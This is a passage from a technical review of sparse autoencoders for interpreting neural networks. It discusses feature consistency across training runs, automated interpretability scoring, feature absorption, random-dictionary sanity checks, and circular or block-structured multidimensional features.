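| With negative weights | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
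| With similarity penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

Separate training runs agreed least on features in the version with the lowest reconstruction error. At these error levels, then, better reconstruction doesn't make runs find more similar features. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since none of the errors is close to zero. Nelson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difficulty of training, though they acknowledge that the dictionaries may also be too small.

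### Replacing the encoder

A poor encoder could cause disagreement between runs, since the dictionary learns from the weights the encoder produces. *Beyond SAEs* tests this by removing the encoder. For each input, an iterative algorithm searches for non-negative weights that balance reconstruction error against an L1 penalty. The penalty makes the weights too small, so the method recalculates the chosen weights without it before using them to update the dictionary. A further term discourages near-copies among vectors that are active together.

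On artificial data with 3,072 to 12,288 factors, this method recovered the factors almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those where ordinary SAEs failed. Across methods and settings, agreement between runs had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true vectors. Agreement is thus a good guide to recovery when a true dictionary exists, but it is uncertain whether one exists for a real network.

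On two vision models and two small language models, the average similarity between runs was 0.84. That is 17.6% higher than the average for six types of SAE, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. For the weights, the improvement over the best type was larger, at 13.3%. So the encoder explains part of the disagreement between runs, but even without it, results on real networks are not close to the near-perfect results on artificial data.

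One of the paper's control experiments shows that duplicate vectors can inflate agreement between runs. Without the term against near-copies, similarity on CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, was 0.85 instead of 0.78. But 5,564 of the 12,288 vectors were duplicates, and removing them lowered the score.

The features also still depended on dictionary size, even with more consistent training. With 3,072 vectors for CLIP, the new method learned a latent for golden retrievers. With 12,288 vectors and about four times as many active, six latents resembled it, responding to details such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. Ordinary SAEs had nearly the same retriever latent at both sizes. High agreement between runs at each size therefore doesn't show which size is right.

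### Changing the data or the model

Changing the training data is a harder test than changing the seed, because a method that only follows the statistics of its data should then give different vectors. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 64 on embeddings of five sets of text: a full collection, the parts built from Wikipedia, the remaining parts, and two random portions. Between pairs of sets, 26% to 59% of the dictionary vectors had a one-to-one match with a similarity of at least 0.7. For principal components, the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%.

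The result doesn't depend much on how latents are matched. The exclusive rule gave 25% to 57%, and comparing when latents fired instead of where their vectors pointed gave 22% to 61%. Latents that were common in both collections were more likely to match, as the theory predicts. The upper figures are close to the 54.5% that Peng and colleagues found when they changed only the seed of a larger dictionary, so changing the text need not reduce agreement much more than retraining with a new seed does.

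Principal components are a weak baseline, however, because they must all be at right angles and so cannot point at thousands of separate clusters of similar texts, as a sparse dictionary can. Cluster centres might also recur across collections without being the network's basic features, so they would be a more demanding baseline. Some of the pairs also shared training text, since the full collection overlaps with the others.

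Peng and colleagues also compared their largest dictionaries, each with 131,072 latents, across the Gemini and Nemotron embedding models. The two models have different numbers of dimensions, so they could not compare the vectors directly and instead measured how closely the latents' activity correlated over the same texts. About 11,000 latents (roughly 8% of each dictionary) matched at a correlation of 0.7, and about 27,000 (roughly 21%) matched at 0.5. Matches included latents for mechanical bearings, comments in source code, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch.

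Peng and colleagues suggest that different models may build their representations from the same features, with larger models learning more of them. The matches fit this idea, but they could also occur if neither model is built from a fixed list of features. Any good embedding model has to distinguish texts about milkvetch from other texts, so two models could share latents for topics like this because the topics are distinct in the texts.

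## Whether learned features match human concepts

To test whether learned features match human concepts, researchers can start from a latent and check whether a short description predicts when it activates, or start from a concept and check whether a single latent detects it.

The two approaches can give different answers. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found that one latent in a small language model responds to apostrophes. It is easy to describe, but it doesn't fire on every apostrophe, because other latents respond to those in words like "we'll" and "don't". Such a latent has high precision, the share of its activations that fall on the concept, but lower recall, the share of the concept's occurrences on which it fires.

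### Scoring a description

Bricken and colleagues, who published their study shortly after Cunningham and colleagues, also found latents with simple meanings, such as Arabic text. A large dictionary has too many latents for people to read one by one, however, so Cunningham and colleagues scored theirs with an automated method that OpenAI researchers had designed for neurons:

1. Run the language model on 50,000 short fragments of web text and record how strongly the latent fires on each token (a word or word fragment), on a scale from 0 to 10.
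2. Take the 20 fragments with the strongest activations and show five of them to GPT-4, which writes a description of what the latent responds to.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5, which guesses the latent's activation on every token of ten other fragments, five with strong activations and five chosen at random.
4. Calculate the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. This is the latent's interpretability score.

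The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.57 (the number 5), 0.55 (the letter W), 0.33 (parts of names), 0.19 (legal terms) and −0.11 ("actions performed by a subject or object"). On average, dictionary vectors in the early layers scored well above single neurons, random directions and the classical linear methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last.

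Scores were similar across dictionary sizes, even when the dictionary had fewer vectors than the layer has dimensions. A high average score is therefore not evidence that a dictionary has the right number of vectors.

The score also depends on which text fragments are used for testing. When Cunningham and colleagues used only random fragments, scores were much lower, though still above the baselines. Strongly activating fragments can make the task too easy. A latent that is active throughout any passage full of numbers will score well with the description "numbers", even if the description predicts none of the variation within a passage. But random fragments rarely include the text that most strongly activates a latent that is seldom active.

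Many later studies ask the second language model only whether the latent fires. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of eight evaluations for SAEs, includes a test of this kind. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports an average score of 0.84 on this test for a public SAE with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Scores varied across repeated runs on the same SAE, so a difference of less than about 0.016 between two single runs is not reliable.

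Zhang and Wang show how a yes-or-no test can fail. Suppose a latent fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up one token in 10,000. A small random test set will probably contain neither. If the language model always predicts that the latent is inactive, the description "Socrates" then gets a perfect score and nobody discovers the second meaning. A test set with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts avoids this problem. But if the non-activating texts are random, few will be near misses, such as a text about Plato.

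### Texts that should activate a latent

Even when a description fits the texts that activate a latent, the latent may fail to activate on many similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they collected 15 short texts that activated it and had a language model write ten new ones like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They didn't give the language model a description of the latent, so a bad description can't cause a low score.

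They applied the test to an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. People rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the original examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it. The failures therefore seem to come from the latents rather than from the new texts.

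The 82 latents are only about 6% of the interpretable ones. However, Tian and colleagues had already excluded almost four fifths of the latents they sampled, which either fired too rarely or often stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut short. The proportion among all latents could be quite different.

Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, and the trend held after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often latents fired. They found the same trend in seven types of smaller SAE. The trend is consistent with absorption, which makes general latents miss more inputs as specific latents multiply, but Tian and colleagues did not identify the cause.

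The test could also miss some gaps. If a latent for dogs never fires on greyhounds, none of its 15 examples will mention a greyhound, and the new texts may not either. The latent could then have high sensitivity by this measure while missing part of the concept "dog".

### The most active latents

Average scores usually give every latent the same weight, although some account for much more of the activation than others. Zhang and Wang define a latent's dominance on input x as its share of the total activation:

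ρᵢ(x) = |zᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |zⱼ(x)|

A latent's dominance on an input is its share of the total activation. If three latents are active with values 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A latent's mean dominance is the average of this share over all inputs. In SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten that fired most often typically accounted for 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs for more than 30%.

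Zhang and Wang's method, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), ranks the latents by mean dominance, divides them into quarters, and tests some from each. Dominance doesn't affect a latent's own score. In each trial, a language model reads the latent's description and three texts, one each from the low, medium and high parts of the latent's activation range, and ranks the texts by predicted activation. The score is the share of trials in which the whole order is correct. Guessing would give about 17%.

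Ranking texts by how strongly they activate a feature reveals errors in the feature's description that a yes-or-no test of whether they activate it misses. For 80 artificial features, Zhang and Wang compared a correct description with one that swapped the high and medium activations. Both descriptions imply that the same texts activate the feature. DAME, a ranking method, scored the correct description higher all 80 times, while no yes-or-no method did so more than 22 times.

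Zhang and Wang then applied DAME to more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs. The table gives the average scores, as percentages, for five of the seven SAE types.

| Type of SAE | Most dominant quarter | Second | Third | Least dominant quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.9 |
| TopK | 59.2 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 64.6 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 66.5 |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5 | 60.8 | 61.9 | 62.1 |
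| JumpReLU | 58.7 | 58.0 | 56.9 | 58.0 |

Across all the SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. The gap remained when Zhang and Wang allowed longer descriptions, compared latents that fired equally often, or changed the language models that wrote and judged the descriptions. It is statistically clear but small, and about a third of the SAEs did not show it. Hedging would produce such a gap, since on artificial data a low k especially distorted the latents for common factors.

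Dominant latents are also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their dictionary vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

Redundant latents don't always fire on the same inputs. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, a latent for "the" fired 316 times and a latent for possessives such as "whose" fired 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Their dictionary vectors had a similarity of 0.74. Zhang and Wang added each vector to activations where neither latent was active, and both raised the model's score for the next word "aim" by a similar amount. They call this pattern sharding. Someone reading the latents' descriptions would count two concepts, although the vectors had nearly the same effect on the output in this test.

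Dominance measures only a latent's share of the SAE's activation, although Zhang and Wang describe the dominant latents as those that contribute most to the model's computation. A latent can activate strongly without having a large effect on later layers, so the finding matters most to people who use activation size to decide which latents to read.

### One latent for each first letter

Testing in the other direction requires concepts with known answers, so Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used the first letters of words. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activations at that word. They then trained a linear probe for each letter, which is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations, with weights learned from labelled examples.

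For each letter, they found the latent whose encoder vector was most similar to the probe. They used public SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from every layer of the model. They compared latents and probes by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

No SAE's letter latents matched the probes' average F1. The letter latents tended to have high precision but low recall in SAEs with few active latents per input, and the reverse in SAEs with many. The best results came at about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these as ideal values, because the results also varied by letter.

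One latent had an F1 of 0.81 for words beginning with "s" and looked clearly like a letter latent. It did not fire on the word "short", which activated a different latent specific to that word. The "short" latent's vector had a similarity of 0.12 to the probe for "s", about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "s" direction.

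To check that the model used this part of the vector, Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" latent. This affected the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the "s" direction from the latent's vector, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from a latent that most readers would describe only as representing the word "short".

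They distinguish absorption from ordinary splitting. In one example of splitting, an SAE had separate latents for words beginning with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". A reader can easily find these two latents and combine them into one concept. They counted such splits by training probes on one latent, then two, and so on, and recording another split whenever an extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03.

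To measure absorption, they looked for words that the original probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's latents fired. A word counted as a case of absorption if one other latent clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer and that latent's vector pointed slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, and the rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out words for which several latents share the letter or the letter's main latent fires weakly.

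Absorption can occur even when the dictionary is the correct size. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four factors. It recovered all four when they were independent. But when a specific factor occurred only together with a more general one, the general factor's latent stopped firing whenever the specific factor was present.

### Single latents and supervised probes

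Letters are an unusual concept, so *SAEBench* includes tests on more ordinary ones, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. The tests choose the k latents that best indicate a concept and train a probe on those alone. One version uses five data sets, and another uses 113. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports these accuracies for the same SAE with 65,000 latents:

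| Version | One latent | Five latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 data sets | 72.2% | 85.2% |
| 113 data sets | 76.3% | 80.0% |

Five latents identify the concepts better than one, so the best single latent usually misses something useful. But this does not show that a typical concept has five parts. A probe for nurses might use a latent for hospitals, which is related to the concept "nurse" but not part of it. The number of latents needed also depends on the desired accuracy. The two versions fit their probes differently, so their rows aren't directly comparable.

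The same study checked these scores on artificial data with known factors. Accuracy with one latent was a fair guide to how well an SAE had recovered the true vectors (rank correlation 0.70). With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 99%, although the average similarity between true and learned vectors ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE with a poor dictionary can therefore still score high when many latents are used.

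Two other tests in *SAEBench* remove the latents for one concept and measure the effect on classifiers for that concept and others. Scores on one test had essentially no correlation with recovery at its standard setting. On the other, an SAE built from the true vectors scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. These results are a reason for caution about removal tests in general, including the one in which Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries did worse.

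Probes that use the original activations are a harder standard. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) summarises a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained one classifier on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and another on the latents of an SAE. The classifiers trained on latents did not outperform those trained on activations, even with little data, unbalanced classes or incorrect labels.

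Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that an SAE cannot add information, because its latents are calculated from the activations. With unlimited labelled data, a classifier trained on the original activations must therefore do at least as well as one trained on the latents. A good dictionary could still help when labelled data is scarce, because the classifier would only have to find the right latent instead of learning a whole direction. The lack of an advantage with scarce data is therefore more informative than the lack of one with plentiful data.

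The concepts may still have directions of their own. A linear probe succeeds only if some direction separates the examples, so its success is compatible with the network representing the concept linearly. The SAE may have split that direction among several latents or mixed it with others. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that comparisons with SAE classifiers depend on the baseline. Some studies report that SAE classifiers beat ones using only a text's last activation vector, but in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests the advantage shrank when the baseline also combined activations from the whole text.

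### Dictionaries with random parts

If SAEs with random vectors scored as well as trained ones, high scores would be poor evidence that an SAE had found anything in the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The dictionary vectors keep their random starting values, and only the encoder and offsets learn.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder vectors stay random, and the SAE learns its thresholds and dictionary vectors.
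- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The dictionary vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

The main experiments used one layer of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. In one comparison, the average interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen version. Accuracy at identifying a concept from a single latent was 0.70 for both the fully trained SAE and the one with a frozen decoder, and 0.65 for the one with a frozen encoder.

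Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether changing the latents could edit one fact without disturbing others, such as changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language French. The trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 when enough latents were active. SAEs with frozen decoders scored 0.57 to 0.62, while soft-frozen ones scored up to 0.78.

The soft-frozen version comes closest to full training, but it is much less random than it sounds, because its limit leaves plenty of room for learning. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to it. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, almost any feature's direction is nearly at right angles to a random vector, with a typical similarity of about 0.02.

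The versions with fully frozen parts did worse on several measures. Using another type of SAE, Korznikov and colleagues found that the fully trained version explained 85% of the variance, the soft-frozen one 79%, and the ones with a frozen decoder or encoder about 60%. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, so the score does reflect some of what training adds.

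The result for single-latent probing is harder to dismiss, because random dictionary vectors did as well as learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will contain some that correlate with almost any group of concepts by chance. The encoder was also trained, so it could produce useful firing patterns even with random dictionary vectors. Interpretability scores have the same limitation. They depend on when a latent fires, not where its vector points, so a latent can be easy to describe even if its vector is not a feature of the network.

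Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not of SAEs themselves. They suggest that clearly outperforming the random versions would be stronger evidence for a new type of SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from a separate experiment in which researchers trained SAEs on language models whose own weights were random. In several settings, average interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models, so the scores need not reflect anything the language model has learned.

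Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weak evidence of a latent's meaning if it is based only on selected activating examples. They consider it moderate evidence if it predicts activation on unseen texts, including texts that don't activate the latent. Stronger evidence requires difficult counterexamples and a description that doesn't fit similar latents equally well. By this standard, the usual automated scores provide at most moderate evidence.

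### Many latents for one concept

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of inputs, such as all texts about dogs, and a latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. They do not assume that each concept should have its own latent. Matching concepts to latents then means comparing sets, and one set can overlap with many others.

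They also allow several latents to represent a concept together, and count the concept as present only when all of them fire. The match can meet three increasingly strict standards. Detection requires all the latents to fire on every example of the concept, but they may fire on other inputs too. Separation also requires that, for each input in the data without the concept, at least one latent does not fire. Approximation further requires the region where all the latents fire to fit the concept closely on possible inputs outside the data.

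In a standard SAE, each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so one latent can separate a concept only if a flat boundary can. Let C be the concept's examples and D the other inputs. The convex hull of a set, Conv, is the smallest region that contains the set and every line segment between two points of the region. For one latent, the condition is that Conv(C) and Conv(D) don't meet, even at the edge of Conv(D). For several latents acting together, it is enough that D lies outside Conv(C) and does not come arbitrarily close to it.

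When a concept's examples form a cluster surrounded by other clusters, no single line separates it from all its neighbours, but several lines together can. In a two-dimensional experiment of this kind, one latent reached an F1 of 0.41, and seven together reached 0.89. However, if other inputs lie between the concept's own examples, no group of latents can separate it in this way. The theorems show only that suitable latents could exist, not that training will find them.

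If combinations of latents can represent concepts, a dictionary can also be complete with far fewer vectors than concepts. With one latent per concept, a million concepts need a million latents. If pairs can represent concepts too, 1,414 latents provide just over a million different labels. That number is an upper limit, because many pairs will never fire together or won't match anything useful.

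A concept can also be split among several latents, any one of which indicates that it is present, as with the apostrophes. Suppose 100 texts mention dogs, and each activates at most one of three latents. Latent A responds to most dogs, latent B to greyhounds and the Greyhound bus company, and latent C to dog and horse pedigrees.

| Latents used | Dog texts found | Other texts found | Precision | Recall | F1 |
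|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | 92% | 60% | 73% |
| B | 25 | 10 | 71% | 25% | 37% |
| C | 15 | 30 | 33% | 15% | 21% |
| A or B | 85 | 15 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| A, B or C | 100 | 45 | 69% | 100% | 82% |

Two latents give the best F1, but finding every dog text takes all three. The number of latents for "dog" therefore depends on how someone weighs missed texts against false alarms. Someone who started from the latents and read only their descriptions would not count C as a dog latent, because its best description is "pedigrees".

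Zhang and colleagues looked for such mismatches in 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using the first-letter task and about 169,000 tokens. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. The tokens it fired on roughly matched the tokens beginning with the letter in only 5% of cases. The latent for "b", for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Many of these latents seemed to respond to a letter near the start of the token rather than exactly at it.

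An automatically generated rule for the "b" latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of 0.55 on the full vocabulary. So a description can do well on a limited test without accurately describing what the latent responds to.

Their results also complicate the view that absorption is a specific concept taking over from a general one. In one SAE, the latent for "s" failed to fire on 682 tokens that begin with the letter. Another latent, for the fragment "st", fired on 306 of these, but it also fired on tokens such as "estanding", which don't begin with "s". For almost all the absorbing latents, the set of tokens they fired on was neither contained in the letter latent's set nor contained all of it. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that absorption can be an overlap between the model's own categories rather than a break in a human hierarchy.

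Other latents had more familiar relationships. When one latent's set lay mostly within that of another fairly specific latent, the broader latent represented a more general term 70% of the time. For example, latents for Reuters and CNN fell under one for news media. But most latents fell under a very broad latent instead, and the sets for weekday latents lay mostly outside the set for the time latent. On this evidence, SAE categories are often close to human ones but rarely have the same boundaries. Most of the evidence comes from spelling, however, and other kinds of concepts may match better.

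### Known and unknown concepts

An imperfect match between features and concepts matters most to someone who already knows which concept to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that this explains why SAEs do badly in some studies and well in others. Where SAEs do badly, the researcher has chosen a concept in advance and is trying to detect it or make the model express it, and a supervised probe or a simple instruction to the model often works better than an SAE. In the studies with positive results, the researcher wants to find out which concepts matter.

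For example, a researcher might want to know what makes people click on news headlines. An SAE trained on headlines produces latents for topics such as protests, economic inequality and cats. The researcher can check which latents predict clicks and then read their descriptions. A supervised probe can't do this, because it needs labels for a concept that someone has already chosen. Peng, Movva and colleagues do not rule out SAEs for known concepts, and cite recent studies with better results on them.

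For this kind of discovery, a latent doesn't have to match a concept exactly. Once a latent has led researchers to suspect that headlines about protests attract more clicks, they can label which headlines are about protests and test the idea without the SAE. Duplicate latents mostly waste researchers' time. Missing concepts are a more serious problem, because researchers may never think to test a concept if no latent leads them to it.

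## Concepts that one direction cannot represent

Most of the tests so far look for a concept along a single direction, where a larger weight means more of the concept. This suits concepts like Arabic text or mentions of dogs, but not days of the week, which don't vary in amount. The teapot's azimuth raised the same difficulty because it runs around a circle.

### Days of the week on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) defines when a feature needs several dimensions. It treats a feature's value as a point in a low-dimensional space instead of a single number. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two simpler features that are either independent or never active together. The paper's example of an independent pair is latitude and longitude. A set of separate directions for dog breeds is also reducible,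 because only one breed is active at a time. Points spread evenly around a circle are irreducible. Knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other under any rotation of the axes, so the coordinates are not independent. Both coordinates are also nonzero at almost every point, so they are often active together.

To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary vectors of existing SAEs for GPT-2 by cosine similarity, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In the plot for one group, the days of the week lay in order around a circle. Plots for two other groups showed the same pattern for months and for years of the twentieth century. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th (days), 28th (months) and 15th (years) on a score for irreducibility. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger open language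 model. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples, and did not know whether few exist or their method had missed some.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the task. For Mistral and Meta's Llama 3 8B, they fitted a plane in which each day had its own position on a circle. They moved the activation at the word "Monday" to the position of another day, and set the part of the activation outside the plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. When they took the plane from the SAE vectors instead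 of fitting it to labelled prompts, the effect at layer 8 was about 78% as large.

The experiment shows that later layers read the day from this plane, but not that they do the arithmetic by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (*Arithmetic in the Wild*, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B computes "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model gave the matching month about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. The circle for the input month was present throughout, but a circle for the answer appeared only several layers after the addition. The sums lie on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so the model does use features with more than one dimension to add, but not the 12-month circle.

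### How many vectors a circle needs

Suppose a network stores a colour's hue as a point on a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary has n vectors spaced evenly around it. If only one vector can be active, the best choice is the one nearest the point. With the best weight, the error is the sine of the angle between them. The worst points lie halfway between two vectors, so the largest error is

sin(π/n)

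The error is about 0.38 with 8 vectors and 0.10 with 32. Halving the error takes about twice as many vectors, and no finite number of vectors eliminates it.

If two vectors can be active at once, four are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. They point in the positive and negative directions along each axis, and a point at angle θ gets the weights |cos θ| and |sin θ|. Three vectors 120 degrees apart would also be enough, as would two if weights could be negative. The number of vectors this concept needs therefore depends on how many can be active at once and whether weights can be negative.

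An L1 penalty favours more vectors even when the reconstruction is already exact. With n vectors and the two nearest ones active, the average penalty is tan(π/n) divided by π/n:

| Vectors on the circle | Largest error with one active | Average L1 penalty with two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 1.01 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 1.003 |

However many vectors there are, adding more lowers the penalty further towards 1, the length of the activation. A TopK SAE has no such incentive to add vectors, but its limit on active latents applies to the whole input, so whether hue gets a second active latent depends on what else in the input has to be represented.

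This assumes that the feature can take every value on the circle. If it has only seven possible values, seven dictionary vectors, with one active at a time, reproduce it exactly.

### Spanning a curve or tiling it

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for the same two kinds of solution in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. A manifold here is a curved shape with few dimensions, such as a circle or the surface of a sphere. They found curved arrangements for age, temperature, colour and days of the week, with similar values close together. An SAE can span such a shape with a small, fixed group of vectors used for every point, or it can tile the shape, with each latent covering its own part.

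They prove a condition under which spanning must occur. Suppose the shape lies in a k-dimensional subspace spanned by k dictionary vectors, and no two vectors in the dictionary have a cosine similarity above μ, ignoring sign. If μ is less than 1/(2k − 1), an ideal sparse decoder that reconstructs the shape accurately will do so with those k vectors. For a plane, μ must be below 1/3. Eight vectors around a circle fail this condition, because neighbours have a similarity of 0.71. Training can produce either kind of dictionary, and the theorem doesn't show which kind it will produce.

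On artificial data, the outcome depended on the number of active latents. Bhalla and colleagues embedded 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions, added a few of them together for each data point, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents. Spanning worked best with about four active. With fewer, the SAE broke the shapes into pieces and used the same vectors for unrelated shapes. With more, it used many overlapping latents for each point, and no small group accounted for a whole shape, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

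SAEs trained on Llama also showed dilution. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE with k between 64 and 256 and, for each shape, added latents one at a time in order of usefulness. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupied. Individual latents covered limited, overlapping ranges. In the case of calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others followed the decade. People also use final digits and decades as concepts, so not every piece of a broken-up shape is arbitrary.

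Grouping the pieces afterwards is possible but unreliable. Two latents that tile neighbouring stretches may have quite different vectors, so Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by when they fire. They used the Ising model, from physics, to estimate how strongly the firing of each latent in a pair raises or lowers the chance that the other fires, after accounting for how often each fires and for the other latents. Latents that span a shape tend to fire together, whereas latents that tile it tend to exclude one another, so strong links of either sign indicate a group. In their comparison on colours, days and temperature, this method separated the groups clearly, but cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not. They also found a group for measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

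Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds could explain why separate training runs find different latents, since many different sets of latents can tile the same shape equally well. A circle alone would not explain the low match rates. If one run has eight vectors evenly spaced around the circle and another has the same eight turned by half a step, each vector still has a similarity of 0.92 with its nearest counterpart, well above the usual matching threshold of 0.7. In four dimensions, two sets of perpendicular axes can be placed so that no vector in one has a similarity above 0.5 with any in the other. The explanation therefore works better for features with several dimensions than for simple curves.

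### A group of vectors for each concept

If concepts occupy several dimensions, a dictionary could assign each one a group of vectors from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, do this with block-sparse featurizers. They divide the dictionary into blocks of b vectors and limit the number of active blocks instead of the number of active vectors:

x ≈ z₁D₁ + … + z_G D_G

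Here G is the number of blocks, D_g holds the vectors in block g, and z_g is a list of b weights. In the simplest version, the method keeps the k blocks whose z_g has the largest norm and sets the rest to zero. The norm of z_g measures how strongly the concept is present, and the proportions of its weights indicate which variety of the concept it is. The weights can be negative. The method doesn't fix the directions of the vectors within a block's subspace, so a single vector isn't meant to be interpreted on its own.

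Fel and colleagues derive this rule by assuming that each activation is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional subspaces, plus noise, and that each subspace is active independently of the others. If every position within a bounded region of an active subspace is equally likely, the most probable explanation of an activation minimises the reconstruction error plus a fixed penalty for each active block, regardless of how many of its vectors are used.

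In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun first tested three versions of their method on artificial sums of circles, spheres and other shapes. For each shape, the best-matching block explained 93% to 97% of the variance, close to the maximum possible 99%. A TopK SAE explained only about 53%, even though it could use its best group of latents while the method was limited to a single block. The data follow the method's assumption, so the result shows that training can find such blocks when they exist, but not that they exist in real networks.

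In DINOv3, a more recent version of Meta's image model, blocks described the activations more compactly than single directions did. Each of the 32,000 blocks could use up to 16 dimensions, but the effective number was two to four for most of them. One block represented the parts of an arch in order from base to top. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, researchers had already found neurons and SAE latents that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. A single block represented the whole range of orientations. It also had a component that repeats every 180 degrees, which explains a puzzling family of neurons that respond twice in each full turn.

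These dimension counts don't show that most visual concepts are irreducible in Engels and colleagues' sense. A method that doesn't penalize extra vectors within a block may put several one-dimensional features in the same block if they often occur together. The counts also come from vision models, and Fel, Kowal and Byun expect other kinds of model to need different designs. Using blocks would change the hypothesis from "one vector per concept" to "one block per concept". The trainer would then have to choose two numbers. Because larger blocks always reconstruct better, Fel and colleagues use description length to choose the block size.

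### Each design assumes a geometry

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that an SAE's design builds in an assumption about how the network arranges its concepts. A latent can represent exactly one concept only if the region of activation space where it fires fits that concept's examples, and the encoder limits the shapes this region can take.

Each latent in a standard ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so these SAEs assume that such a boundary can separate each concept from all the others. In a TopK SAE, only the k latents with the largest values are active, so each latent is active in regions shaped like pyramids with their points at a common centre. This design assumes that concepts differ in angle. Its fixed k also suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

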